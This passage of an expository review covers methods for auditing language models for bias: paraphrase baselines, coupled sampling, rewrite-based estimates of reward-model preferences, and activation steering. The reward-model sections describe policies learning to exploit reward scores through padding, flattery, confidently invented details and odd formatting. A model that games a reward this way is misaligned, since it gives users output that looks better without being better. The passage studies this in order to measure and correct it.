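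The paraphrases matched the gender edits better than the changes of tone. The gender edits typically altered very little, and 98% of their paraphrases came within half a point of the target size. Edits that made the language colourful or uncertain usually changed more than half the text. Of the 196 edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 had a paraphrase that close to the target, and the long paraphrases could also change the meaning. When GPT-5.2 paraphrased the post from the woman whose arms hurt, it added that the pain was "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and had her ask whether it was urgent. A doctor might care about both additions. Finding no effect of uncertain language is therefore weaker evidence than finding no effect of gender.

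The re-analysis also leaves open whether models are less stable than people. A model that reacts to every rewording could be less stable than a medical student even if it reacts no more to gender than to other changes. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares models with ten physicians, using 6,232 versions of clinical cases. One analysis includes only cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same after the rewrite. On these cases, the physicians' average accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0.

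This is good evidence of instability, but the rewrites again included no plain paraphrase, so the cause could be something other than gender or tone. Across all the cases, DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy at judging whether a patient needs a visit fell from 82.8% to 59.6% when gender was swapped and to 59.5% when it was removed. Because the two edits lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount, the most likely cause is something they share, such as having GPT-4o rewrite the text.

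### DiscrimEval and Bias-in-Bios

Yang and colleagues applied the same baseline to two tests of social bias and got opposite results. Both tests use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of an answer. An increase of 1 in log-odds raises a 50% probability to 73%.

DiscrimEval consists of invented decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with the person's age, race and gender filled into a template. Tamkin and colleagues published it in 2023 with an audit of Claude 2.0. Yang and colleagues used 70 of its scenarios to compare a white 60-year-old man with 14 alternatives, each differing from him in one trait. In Llama 3.1 70B, making him Black raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.00 on average, and the general pattern resembled the one reported for Claude 2.0. But in both this model and the smaller one, none of the 14 changes had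 an effect significantly different from that of a paraphrase of the same size.

Bias-in-Bios is a collection of professional biographies labelled by occupation and gender. The researchers took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, in equal numbers of men and women, and asked two Qwen3 models which of the two jobs each person had. They estimated the effect of gender with a regression,

Δ = β × d + error,

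where Δ is the log-odds of "professor" for the gender-swapped biography minus the log-odds for the paraphrase, and d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The estimate of β was about −0.5 in both models, so making the person a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by half a unit. This effect was far too consistent to be chance, but it rarely changed an answer. The models' log-odds varied from one biography to another by 15 to 20 units, and a shift of half a unit matters only near zero. In the larger model, the swap flipped just 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did.

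Surprisingly, a difference of half a unit remained statistically significant in the comparison while a difference of a full unit did not. This is partly because the first came from 4,472 biographies and the second from only 70 scenarios. A t statistic grows with the square root of the sample size, so we can use the published p-values to estimate roughly what 70 biographies would have shown. The JSD test on the larger Qwen model would typically have produced a t value of about 1, which is too small to be evidence of an effect. The regression would have produced one above 2.6, which is enough to pass an ordinary 5% test. So if the researchers had tested Bias-in-Bios the way they tested DiscrimEval, they would probably have missed its gender effect as well.

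### What the comparison misses

The other part of the explanation is that JSD and flip rates measure how far the answers move but not in which direction. Suppose that making an applicant Black raised the log-odds of approval by 1 in all 70 scenarios, and that paraphrasing raised it by 1 in 35 scenarios and lowered it by 1 in the other 35. The shifts would be about equally large, so a test on JSD would find no difference between the two edits, even though the model favoured Black applicants every time. Yang and colleagues defend their DiscrimEval result by pointing out that JSD was among the most sensitive measures in their simulations. But the simulated shifts were equally likely to go up or down, and the simulations did not include the regression, so they provide little evidence about detecting a preference that always goes the same way.

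Even for unsigned effects, a null result means only that the researchers could not distinguish the edit's effect from a paraphrase's. In the MedQA experiment, the 8B model's p-value of 0.272 implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points for the difference in flip rates. The gender swap's true flip rate could therefore be up to about 3 points higher than the paraphrase's. Flip rates are also insensitive to small effects because they rise only with the square of an effect, as the formula from Bellibatlu and colleagues shows. Yang and colleagues say that their null results do not prove there is no effect, and that paraphrases that alter the meaning make the test stricter than intended.

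The paraphrase objection is therefore weaker against audits that test a net effect, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with McNemar's test. If rewording a loan application flips decisions equally often in both directions, the flips cancel out on average and only make the estimate of the net effect less precise. A model's general sensitivity to wording cannot by itself explain why its approvals consistently favoured applicants from minority religions.

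Yang and colleagues found that rewording a medical question can push a model's answers in one direction. They used Q-Pain, a set of 50 descriptions of patients in pain. An earlier study had found with it that GPT-2 Large, an old and weak model, refused some groups treatment more often, especially Asian men. Yang and colleagues compared eight combinations of race and gender in 28 pairs and found significant differences in five. They then paraphrased one description in each pair without changing the patient's race or gender. The paraphrase significantly shifted the average probability of refusal in 18 of the 28 cases. Random shifts up and down would have cancelled, because the test averages signed differences.

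Four of the five demographic differences came with a significant paraphrase effect, which the researchers take as a sign that apparent racial bias may largely be general sensitivity to changes in wording. That inference is loose, since two significant effects can still differ in size or direction. In a more informative second analysis, the researchers estimated how the log-odds of treatment changed when a white man was rewritten as Black or Asian, relative to each of the two baselines.

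| GPT-2 Large, change in log-odds of treatment | Relative to paraphrase | Relative to fixed sentence |
|---|---:|---:|
| White man becomes Black | +0.117 | +0.034 |
| White man becomes Asian | −0.004 | −0.087 |

The only significant result is the −0.087 for Asian patients, and it disappears when the comparison is with a paraphrase. But changing the baseline moved the estimates for both Black and Asian patients by 0.083, evidently because the white patient did worse in the paraphrased text than in the text with the added sentence. The gap between Black and Asian patients is 0.121 with either baseline, because a shift that affects both estimates equally cancels out. So a paraphrase that itself affects the results can hide a racial difference or create one.

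Bias-in-Bios largely avoided this problem because half the swaps went from male to female and half the other way, so any constant shift in the model's answers caused by paraphrasing cancelled out. Having the rewriter produce both versions of a text helps in a similar way. Neither design helps if only one version causes the shift, for instance because the model reacts to an unusual name.

Race had no significant effect on the two Qwen3 models' answers on Q-Pain with either baseline. *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026) reports a much larger effect from changing the answer options. Adding a medium dose lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy in choosing a dose by 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, about equally for all demographic groups.

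### Resampling noise and coupled sampling

Sensitivity to wording differs from resampling noise, which is the disagreement between repeated runs of an unchanged prompt. A model that always picks its most likely answer has no resampling noise but may still be sensitive to wording, because rewording the prompt changes the probabilities of its answers.

Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to every original and rewritten case in MedPerturb. In 14 of the 24 comparisons, the rewrite changed the answers more than resampling did, including two comparisons in which the 70B model responded to a gender swap. Of those 14 effects, 12 were indistinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase. An auditor who controls only for resampling noise would therefore report many effects that any edit might have caused. The count of 12 is somewhat uncertain because the two sets of tests used different statistics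 and the paraphrase test is more demanding.

Coupled sampling removes much of the resampling noise by using the same random draws for both versions of the input. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) both rely on a known method for sampling tokens. It adds a random number to the logarithm of each possible next token's probability, then picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, each token is picked with exactly its original probability. All the randomness is in the added numbers, so an auditor can change the prompt and reuse them.

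Suppose an edit raises the probability of "yes" in a one-word decision from 0.50 to 0.52. With separate draws, the two answers differ half the time, almost entirely by chance. With shared draws, the edit can only turn a "no" into a "yes", so the answers differ in 2% of runs, which is the size of the effect. The average net effect is the same either way, because sharing draws doesn't change how often each version gets a "yes". In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) used shared draws to compare models on standard benchmarks and needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions.

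For a one-word answer, starting both runs from the same random seed is enough to keep the random draws the same. If the auditor edits the model's output partway through and lets it continue, reusing the seed would restart the random numbers from the beginning, so Chatzi and colleagues save the generator's position at every token. They used this method to look for bias in records of 114 fictional people written by Llama 3 8B. The men and women had the same median income. But when they changed a person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the original draws, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

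Using shared draws does not show which property of an edit changed the output. In another experiment, the model wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who reaches a legendary island and loses everything she loves. The researchers renamed her Maeve and reused the draws. The first few sentences were almost the same, but Captain Maeve wishes for her lost love on the island and gets him back. The change of name must have caused the new ending, since nothing else differed. Testing more names and a paraphrase would help show whether the model associates Maeve with happier stories or would have changed the ending after any small edit.

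## Rewriting twice to learn what reward models reward

Developers train language models on reward models' scores, so a language model can learn to produce whatever those scores favour, even if it has nothing to do with quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) used a reward model called FsfairX to pick the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama 3 8B on these choices. The model's answers on a standard test became 20% longer. When the researchers subtracted a length penalty from the same scores, the trained model's answers were 4% shorter than the original model's. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on the scores of another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. The average answer grew from 274 to 331 words, but its quality, as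 rated by Claude Sonnet 5, rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10.

Neither experiment shows whether the reward model rewards length itself or something that usually comes with it. Rewriting can separate the two if the rewriter's off-target changes don't distort the scores. Reber and colleagues deal with these changes by rewriting every text a second time, instead of using a paraphrase baseline.

### Comparing long and short answers

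Existing long and short responses can get different average scores even if the reward model ignores length, because they also differ in other ways. Comparing existing loan applications that do and don't mention religion has the same problem. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points to any response that covers the whole question and 0 to any other. If 80% of the long responses and 30% of the short ones cover the whole question, the averages are 1.6 and 0.6. The 1-point difference would look like an effect of length, though length has no effect on the score.

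### One rewrite or two

Write R(y) for the score of response y, and Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) for the rewriter's versions of y with and without the target attribute. For a response that already has the attribute, the single-rewrite estimate of the attribute's effect is

R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)).

The method of Reber and colleagues, called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), restores the attribute with a second rewrite and leaves the original's score out of the calculation:

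R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

For a response that lacks the attribute, the rewriter adds it and then removes it. The overall estimate is the average over all responses.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews, with "starts with a vowel" as the target attribute because it should not affect a reward model's score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One altered review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o removed the opening two words as instructed, but also corrected the spelling. The second rewrite put "It was" back, correctly spelled.

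| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the reward model penalised an opening vowel. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

Let e be the true effect of the attribute and c the number of points a text gains from the rewriter's tidying. The single estimate is e − c for a response with the attribute and e + c for a response without it. These errors cancel if half the responses have the attribute and both halves need the same amount of tidying. In the typo experiment, only the vowel reviews needed tidying, and in a real audit nobody knows how much each half needs. RATE removes c from each half separately.

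Rewriting twice can also correct for some failed rewrites. In a dialogue dataset, one response asked the user to clarify what "task rabbit" meant. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the response positive, but it explained the service Task Rabbit instead, which raised the score from 0.077 to 0.108. When GPT-4o then made the text negative, it kept the explanation, and the score fell to 0.094. The single estimate of the effect of positive sentiment is 0.031, most of which probably came from answering the question. The double estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is 0.014.

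A second rewrite does not help when the attribute makes no sense for the text. Two rewrites turned a neutral question about how to fold clothes into one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues therefore kept only datasets in which the attribute was clearly defined.

The method is cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60.

### Two assumptions and how they fail

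Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. They describe these as sufficient conditions, so the method may also work in some cases that violate them.

One assumption of RATE is that the rewriter's off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. A rewriter that corrects every typo, whether it is adding or removing the attribute, satisfies this. But suppose the rewriter adds a bulleted list whenever it lengthens a response and removes the list whenever it shortens one. If the reward model gives 1 point for a list and nothing for length, the long version always scores 1 point more. RATE then estimates a length effect of 1 when the true effect is 0. A second rewrite can't correct this because it also changes the list along with the length.

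The other assumption is additivity, which means that off-target features may change the score, but not by an amount that depends on the target attribute. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for having no typos and 1 more point for length, but only if there are no typos. If all the original responses contain typos, making them longer without fixing the typos doesn't change their scores. But the rewriter fixes the typos in both versions, so RATE compares a long response with a short one, both without typos, and reports an effect of 1, which is correct only for responses without typos. A developer might care more about those responses, since language models in training rarely misspell words.

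### Tests with planted correlations

As the researchers added typos to more of the words in the vowel reviews, the simple comparison of averages and the single-rewrite estimate both fell further below zero, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

In another test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model because it should not react to length. They resampled film reviews so that the share of long reviews rose in steps from 50% to 100% among the positive ones, with the opposite change among the negative ones. The comparison of averages followed this planted correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while RATE's estimate did not change. In a third test, they planted a correlation between helpfulness and complexity in 5,148 responses, and RATE's estimate of the effect of helpfulness again stayed roughly constant.

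These experiments are good evidence that correlations in the data do not bias RATE's estimates. They are weaker evidence that RATE measures the size of an effect accurately, because the expected effect was zero in two tests and unknown in the third. The typo test also favoured RATE, because GPT-4o corrects spelling whichever way it is rewriting.

### Is there a length bias?

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the comparison of averages suggested. They conclude that the well-known "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of that comparison. NCSOFT designed one of the models to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length. RATE's estimates indicate that the improvement was smaller than it looked and that the correction may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

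Yet training on FsfairX's choices made Llama 3's answers 20% longer. The two findings are compatible because training reinforces whatever correlates with high scores among the available responses, so a model can learn to write longer answers because the long responses were more complete. The simple comparison is more useful for predicting how long answers will get, but repairing the reward model requires knowing the causal effect.

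The answer also depends on what the extra words contain. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrite but told the rewriter to pad responses with uninformative wording. The models tested preferred the padded version 60.1% of the time. People also judged 100 pairs for each of five features, with three votes per pair, and reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases on average. The strongest preference in the study was for responses formatted as lists, at 89.5%, but people usually preferred the lists too, so this was not the worst fault. Flattery was a clearer problem for language models used as judges, which chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

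Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer averaging 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477. An old model built on DeBERTa preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one more often when the correct answer was padded. Several recent models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, did so less often. Only the padded answers had been rewritten, so changes other than length may have contributed to the gap. However, the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote both the originals and the padded versions.

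To test other biases, Fein and colleagues used fixed phrases, which rule out off-target changes. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, it favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

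### The rewriter's own style

A rewriter also leaves its own style in a text, which may affect reward models' scores. To test this, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 responses was under ten open language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. From each model's result they subtracted the median for the other nine, so a high value means that the text is unusually typical of that model. These values correlated only weakly with the reward models' scores, with average absolute correlations of 0.08 to 0.12. But every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with particular language models, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how it ranked the responses.

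These are correlations in existing text, so they have the same weakness as the comparison of long and short answers. Responses typical of a certain Qwen model may score well because they are better. A causal test would need the same content in two styles.

Still, even a modest style preference matters in these audits, because most of the effects they measure are also modest. When GPT-4o rewrites a person's film review, the result reads more like GPT-4o. A single-rewrite estimate includes the effect of that style on the reward model's score, and RATE removes this effect only if both versions have the style equally. They may not when the audit is about length. If GPT-4o shortens a long answer, most of the remaining words may still be the author's, but it has to add its own words to lengthen the answer again. A preference for GPT-4o's prose would then look like a preference for length, and an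 aversion to that prose would hide a real preference for length. Fein and colleagues consider it plausible that the styles of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models affect reward model scores, but they could not check, because the calculation requires token probabilities that these companies do not provide.

Using several rewriters reduces the risk that a result comes from the habits of one company's model. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) repeated the final tests in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and accepted a result only if it held up across rewriters. This doesn't guard against habits that all three models share, such as good spelling.

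A placebo edit corrects for off-target changes much as a paraphrase baseline does. In *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026), a language model answers questions from retrieved documents that another model has rewritten. The researchers mask the correct answer in the text, measure how much the score drops, and subtract the drop from masking a different span. Both edits insert the same mask token, so the token's own effect cancels out. This works well because the two edits differ only in which words they mask. It is much harder to think of a placebo for lengthening a text.

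### Finding preferences that nobody listed

RATE measures an attribute that the auditor has already chosen, whereas Wang and colleagues use language models to choose the attributes. One model reads sampled responses with their scores and proposes attributes that seem to go with high scores. A rewriter makes two versions of each response, one with the attribute and one without, and another model then writes variations on the most promising attributes. They search for attributes that raise the reward model's score but that Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human judgement, rates as defects.

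They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models at the time. Of 17 candidates, 10 passed a final test on new prompts. The strangest was a preference, in answers about politics, for three spaces between words instead of one. The search found it by accident, after a typo in one sampled response led the proposing model to suggest typos as an attribute. Typos lowered the score, as did its next idea, doubled words, but extra spacing raised it by 0.91 points. Confidently invented details about events that never happened also raised the score, by 2.52 points, although Claude preferred the invented version in only 15.6% of comparisons.

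Some preferences appeared only for certain prompts. List formatting raised the score by 2.30 points in how-to guides but by only 0.02 points in a broad mixture of prompts. In 13 of the 20 topics, the method found no bias that passed the filters. It can miss attributes that none of the sampled responses contain.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a model to propose the attributes, which the paper calls mechanisms. The model takes two responses to the same prompt, one scored higher than the other, and describes behaviours that might explain the difference. A rewriter adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. Proposals that pass both tests become preferred examples for training the model, and an equal number of the others become rejected examples.

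On 300 new pairs scored by FsfairX, 48.44% of the best trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 35.57% for GPT-4o and 32.33% for the same explainer before this training. The best explainers for the other two reward models reached 41.43% and 45.32%.

Requiring both tests gives some protection against off-target changes, even though each response is rewritten only once. Suppose the behaviour adds e points to the score and the rewriter's tidying adds c points, where c can be negative. Adding the behaviour then changes the score by e + c, and removing it changes the score by c − e. To pass both tests, the first change must be positive and the second negative. This requires e to be larger than |c|, so tidying alone can't pass both tests.

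The 48.44% is hard to interpret without a baseline. If irrelevant edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter would pass both tests. The true baseline could be higher, because He and colleagues chose one response for its low score and the other for its high score, and almost any change to an unusually low-scoring text may improve it. They compare their explainer with other explainers rather than with irrelevant edits, so their results show that the training helped, but not how many explanations are right.

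### Repairing the reward model

He and colleagues examined 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B and derived six suspect features: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details back, broadening the scope beyond the question, assertive phrasing and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. They then had GPT-4o add these features to responses that people had rejected, and retrained the reward models to keep preferring the better response. For comparison, they retrained each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy in percent on two tests of resistance to superficial features.

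| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted rewrites |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

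On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced at least 60% of each improvement. The targeted rewrites added more on JudgeBiasBench, except for the Skywork model, which had the least room to improve. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of general ability, rose by 1.7 points for FsfairX and fell by 1.3 and 0.4 points for the other two models.

Liu and colleagues' method, BiasReducer, starts from a fixed list of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. It uses rewrites to learn how the reward model represents each attribute. A separate term absorbs any change common to all the rewrites, much as RATE's second rewrite cancels such changes. BiasReducer then adjusts only the model's final scoring layer, choosing which attributes to correct for each new dataset. Across five reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 8.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard,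 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. The 18-point gain raised average accuracy from 32.8% to only 50.8%, about what guessing would achieve.

Both studies tested RM-Mistral-7B on JudgeBiasBench. BiasReducer raised its accuracy from 63.2% to 76.6%, a larger gain than the 5.5 points from RewardExplainer's data. But the unmodified model's accuracy differed by almost 6 points between the studies, so the test conditions must have differed and the gains are not directly comparable. More importantly, the methods differ in what they can correct. BiasReducer's fixed list includes close counterparts to padding and assertive phrasing, but not to repeating the user's details, broadening the scope or using triple spaces. However, a fixed list is easier to check and reuse, and it does not depend on a language model guessing the right explanation.

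Correcting a known bias can also go too far. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on rewritten examples, which reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, but disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before retraining, these models had favoured lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, so training against both features moved them further from human preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns of a related problem, in which correcting one bias at a time redirects training pressure towards others.

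### Language models as judges

Developers also ask general-purpose language models to compare or grade responses, and these judges have hidden preferences too. *BiasScope* (2026) uses language models to search for unknown preferences and introduces JudgeBench-Pro, a harder test on which even powerful models make many errors. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) extract recurring concepts from numerical representations of more than 27,000 response pairs, without rewriting any responses, and find which concepts predict the choices of three judges. This can reveal preferences nobody thought to test, but showing that they cause the judges' choices still requires a paired test.

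Combining several judges does not solve the problem if they share a bias. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves this for a simple case. Suppose every judge's score is a mixture of two independent influences, quality and formatting, which vary by the same amount and affect the judges in different patterns. A different pair of influences, each a blend of quality and formatting, would produce exactly the same distribution of scores. We therefore cannot tell which pattern comes from quality, however much the judges agree.

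Paired rewrites provide the missing information because they are meant to change the formatting but not the quality. Shin and Sala record how each judge's score shifts between the two versions, find the patterns in which the judges shift together, and give those patterns less weight in the combined score. With panels of 11 or 20 small models, their method beat the existing methods on 11 of 12 datasets. The average error in predicting Yelp ratings fell from 0.69 to 0.51, and the largest gain in accuracy was 5.3 percentage points, on RewardBench 2.

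If all the rewrites score higher than the originals, RATE treats the increase as a side effect of rewriting and cancels it. Shin and Sala deliberately keep it, because a consistent increase can itself be a bias, such as one toward whichever answer comes first. Keeping it is safe when software swaps the order of two answers and changes nothing else. But when a language model does the rewriting, the new version may really be better, and their method would then discount some of the quality it is meant to measure. In their experiments the rewriter, Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of the judges, so part of any increase could come from that judge's bias toward its own prose.

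## Intervening inside the model instead of on its input

Even a clean rewrite of an input shows only that the decision changed, not why. An auditor with a copy of the model can instead keep the text the same and change the activations, the numbers the model computes while processing it.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose a model screens the same résumé under the names Greg and Emily and recommends Emily more often. It may have inferred gender from the name and used it, or the name may have mattered for another reason, such as being rarer or suggesting an older applicant. If the model represents gender as a pattern of activations, that pattern is a mediator, meaning it lies on the causal path from the name to the decision. Causal mediation analysis separates the part of the name's effect that passes through the mediator from the part that doesn't.

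Write M(x, z) for the probability of an interview when the résumé carries name x and the gender representation has the value z. Let z(Greg) and z(Emily) be the values the model computes on its own for each name. To find M(Greg, z(Emily)), the auditor records the representation while the model reads Emily's résumé, pastes it over the one for Greg's, and lets the model finish. The results might look like this:

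| | Representation from Greg | Representation from Emily |
|---|---:|---:|
| Résumé says Greg | 50% | 54% |
| Résumé says Emily | 52% | 56% |

The three effects are

total effect = M(Emily, z(Emily)) − M(Greg, z(Greg)) = 56 − 50 = 6 points,

direct effect = M(Emily, z(Greg)) − M(Greg, z(Greg)) = 52 − 50 = 2 points,

indirect effect = M(Greg, z(Emily)) − M(Greg, z(Greg)) = 54 − 50 = 4 points.

An input rewrite measures only the total effect, because changing the name also changes the representation. It would measure the same 6 points in a model that ignores gender and favours the name Emily. It can also miss a dependence on gender. If the direct effect were −4 points and the indirect effect +4, a name swap would show no effect.

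The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total. Suppose the combination of Greg's name and Emily's representation had produced 51% instead of 54%. The direct effect would still be 2 points and the total 6, but the indirect effect would be 1. The remaining 3 points appear only when the name and the representation change together.

### From single words to whole concepts

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They took it from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who illustrated it with a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease, so it is a mediator.

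In one example, a model continued "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1%, a ratio of "he" to "she" of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the relative increase in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. Part of this effect reflects ordinary English usage, since even a model with no stereotype about nurses should prefer "he" after "man".

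They then looked for the components of GPT-2 that carry such effects. One test used sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could end with "was caring", referring to the nurse, or "was screaming", referring to the farmer. The smallest standard version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Giving 10 of them the values they would have had with "he" in place of "she" changed the output as much as doing this to all 144.

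The same model's neurons behaved differently. In the nurse-to-man test, their indirect effects added up to 4.0 when measured one at a time, but changing all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. An auditor who tested neurons one at a time could conclude that none of them matters much. The split between direct and indirect effects also depends on what the auditor counts as the mediator. If the mediator includes every neuron, the direct effect is zero by definition.

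Vig and colleagues still had to write the changed sentences. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, considered this too difficult for most concepts, so they removed the concept from the model's representations instead. To remove gender, they trained a copy of BERT further until a classifier could hardly recover it from the representations, while a second training task kept race recoverable. They trained one mood classifier on the ordinary representations and another on the altered ones, and took the difference between the two classifiers' predictions as the effect of gender.

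They checked this on template sentences such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", where swapping Sara for Dan gives the true effect. The table gives the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the possible moods. The last column shows results for an existing erasure method that isn't designed to protect other concepts.

| Concept and training data | True effect | CausaLM | Erasure without protection |
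|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gender, unrelated to mood | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender, correlated with mood | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race, unrelated to mood | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race, correlated with mood | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

Feder and colleagues suggest that the unprotected method overestimates effects because it also erases related information, an off-target change inside the model. CausaLM came much closer, but its estimate for the smallest effect was more than three times too high. Two separately trained classifiers will disagree slightly even about a concept that neither uses, and adding up absolute differences counts that disagreement as an effect. This is a serious weakness for fairness audits, where most effects are small.

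### Auditing with steering vectors

More recent work changes a model's activations without retraining the model. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) use steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that strengthen or weaken a concept when added to the activations. To find a gender vector, they ran texts with gendered language through the model and compared the activations, giving more weight to texts that the model associated strongly with one gender.

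For the audit, they deleted explicit mentions of gender from each test case and edited the activations at one layer:

h′ = h − (gender component of h) + λv,

where h stands for the original activations, v for the vector and λ for the strength. The subtraction removes any gender signal left over from the text. They repeated this for eleven values of λ, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), and fitted a straight line to the resulting decisions. The slope is the model's sensitivity to gender.

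They simulated four kinds of decision with open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, some of them specialised in law, finance or medicine:

- whether to convict a defendant, or impose a death sentence, on the sole evidence of something the defendant said in African American or mainstream white English
- whether a loan applicant is a good or bad credit risk, using 1,000 German profiles
- whether to admit a student, given grades, activities, recommendation letters and a first name
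- which answer to a medical exam question is correct

For admissions and medical questions, steering and input changes both mostly showed differences below 1 percentage point. In the other two tasks, the two methods often gave conflicting results. The table shows some of the clearest cases, along with results for a second vector that Cyberey and colleagues derived from different texts.

| Model and outcome | Input test | Steering | Second vector |
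|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1, bad credit, women compared with men | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.8 |
| Fin-Llama3, bad credit, women compared with men | +1.1 | −3.7 | −2.2 |
| Ministral, conviction, Black compared with white | −0.3 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| Saul-7B, conviction, Black compared with white | +2.9 | +19.7 | +4.6 |

The columns are not strictly comparable. The input test measures the gap between two groups, while the slope measures the change per unit of λ, and the size of that unit depends on how the researchers scaled the vector.

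Another input test gives the best support for the credit results. Cyberey and colleagues inserted first names instead of stating the applicant's gender. With only the most strongly gendered names, Llama 3.1 rated women as bad risks 4.3 points less often than men, close to the steering result. For Fin-Llama3, names also reversed the direction found with stated gender and agreed with steering. So steering revealed a real effect that the first input test missed, but a better input test could reveal it too. When the researchers included names given to one sex about 90% of the time, however, Llama 3.1's gap fell to 1.3 points. Those names still signal gender clearly, so the most strongly gendered names may differ in some other way, such as their rarity or the ethnicity they suggest.

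The result for Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, is harder to interpret. The input test in the table changed the defendant's dialect. In a second input test, which stated the defendant's race instead, Saul-7B convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often than white ones, while steering towards "Black" made convictions more likely. Cyberey and colleagues think the conflict between the two input tests suggests that such tests are unreliable. It could equally mean that the model reacts differently to dialect and to stated race, which an auditor would want to know. The race vector came from the same collections of dialect sentences as the test cases, so it may capture informal English as well as race.

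### What else a steering vector changes

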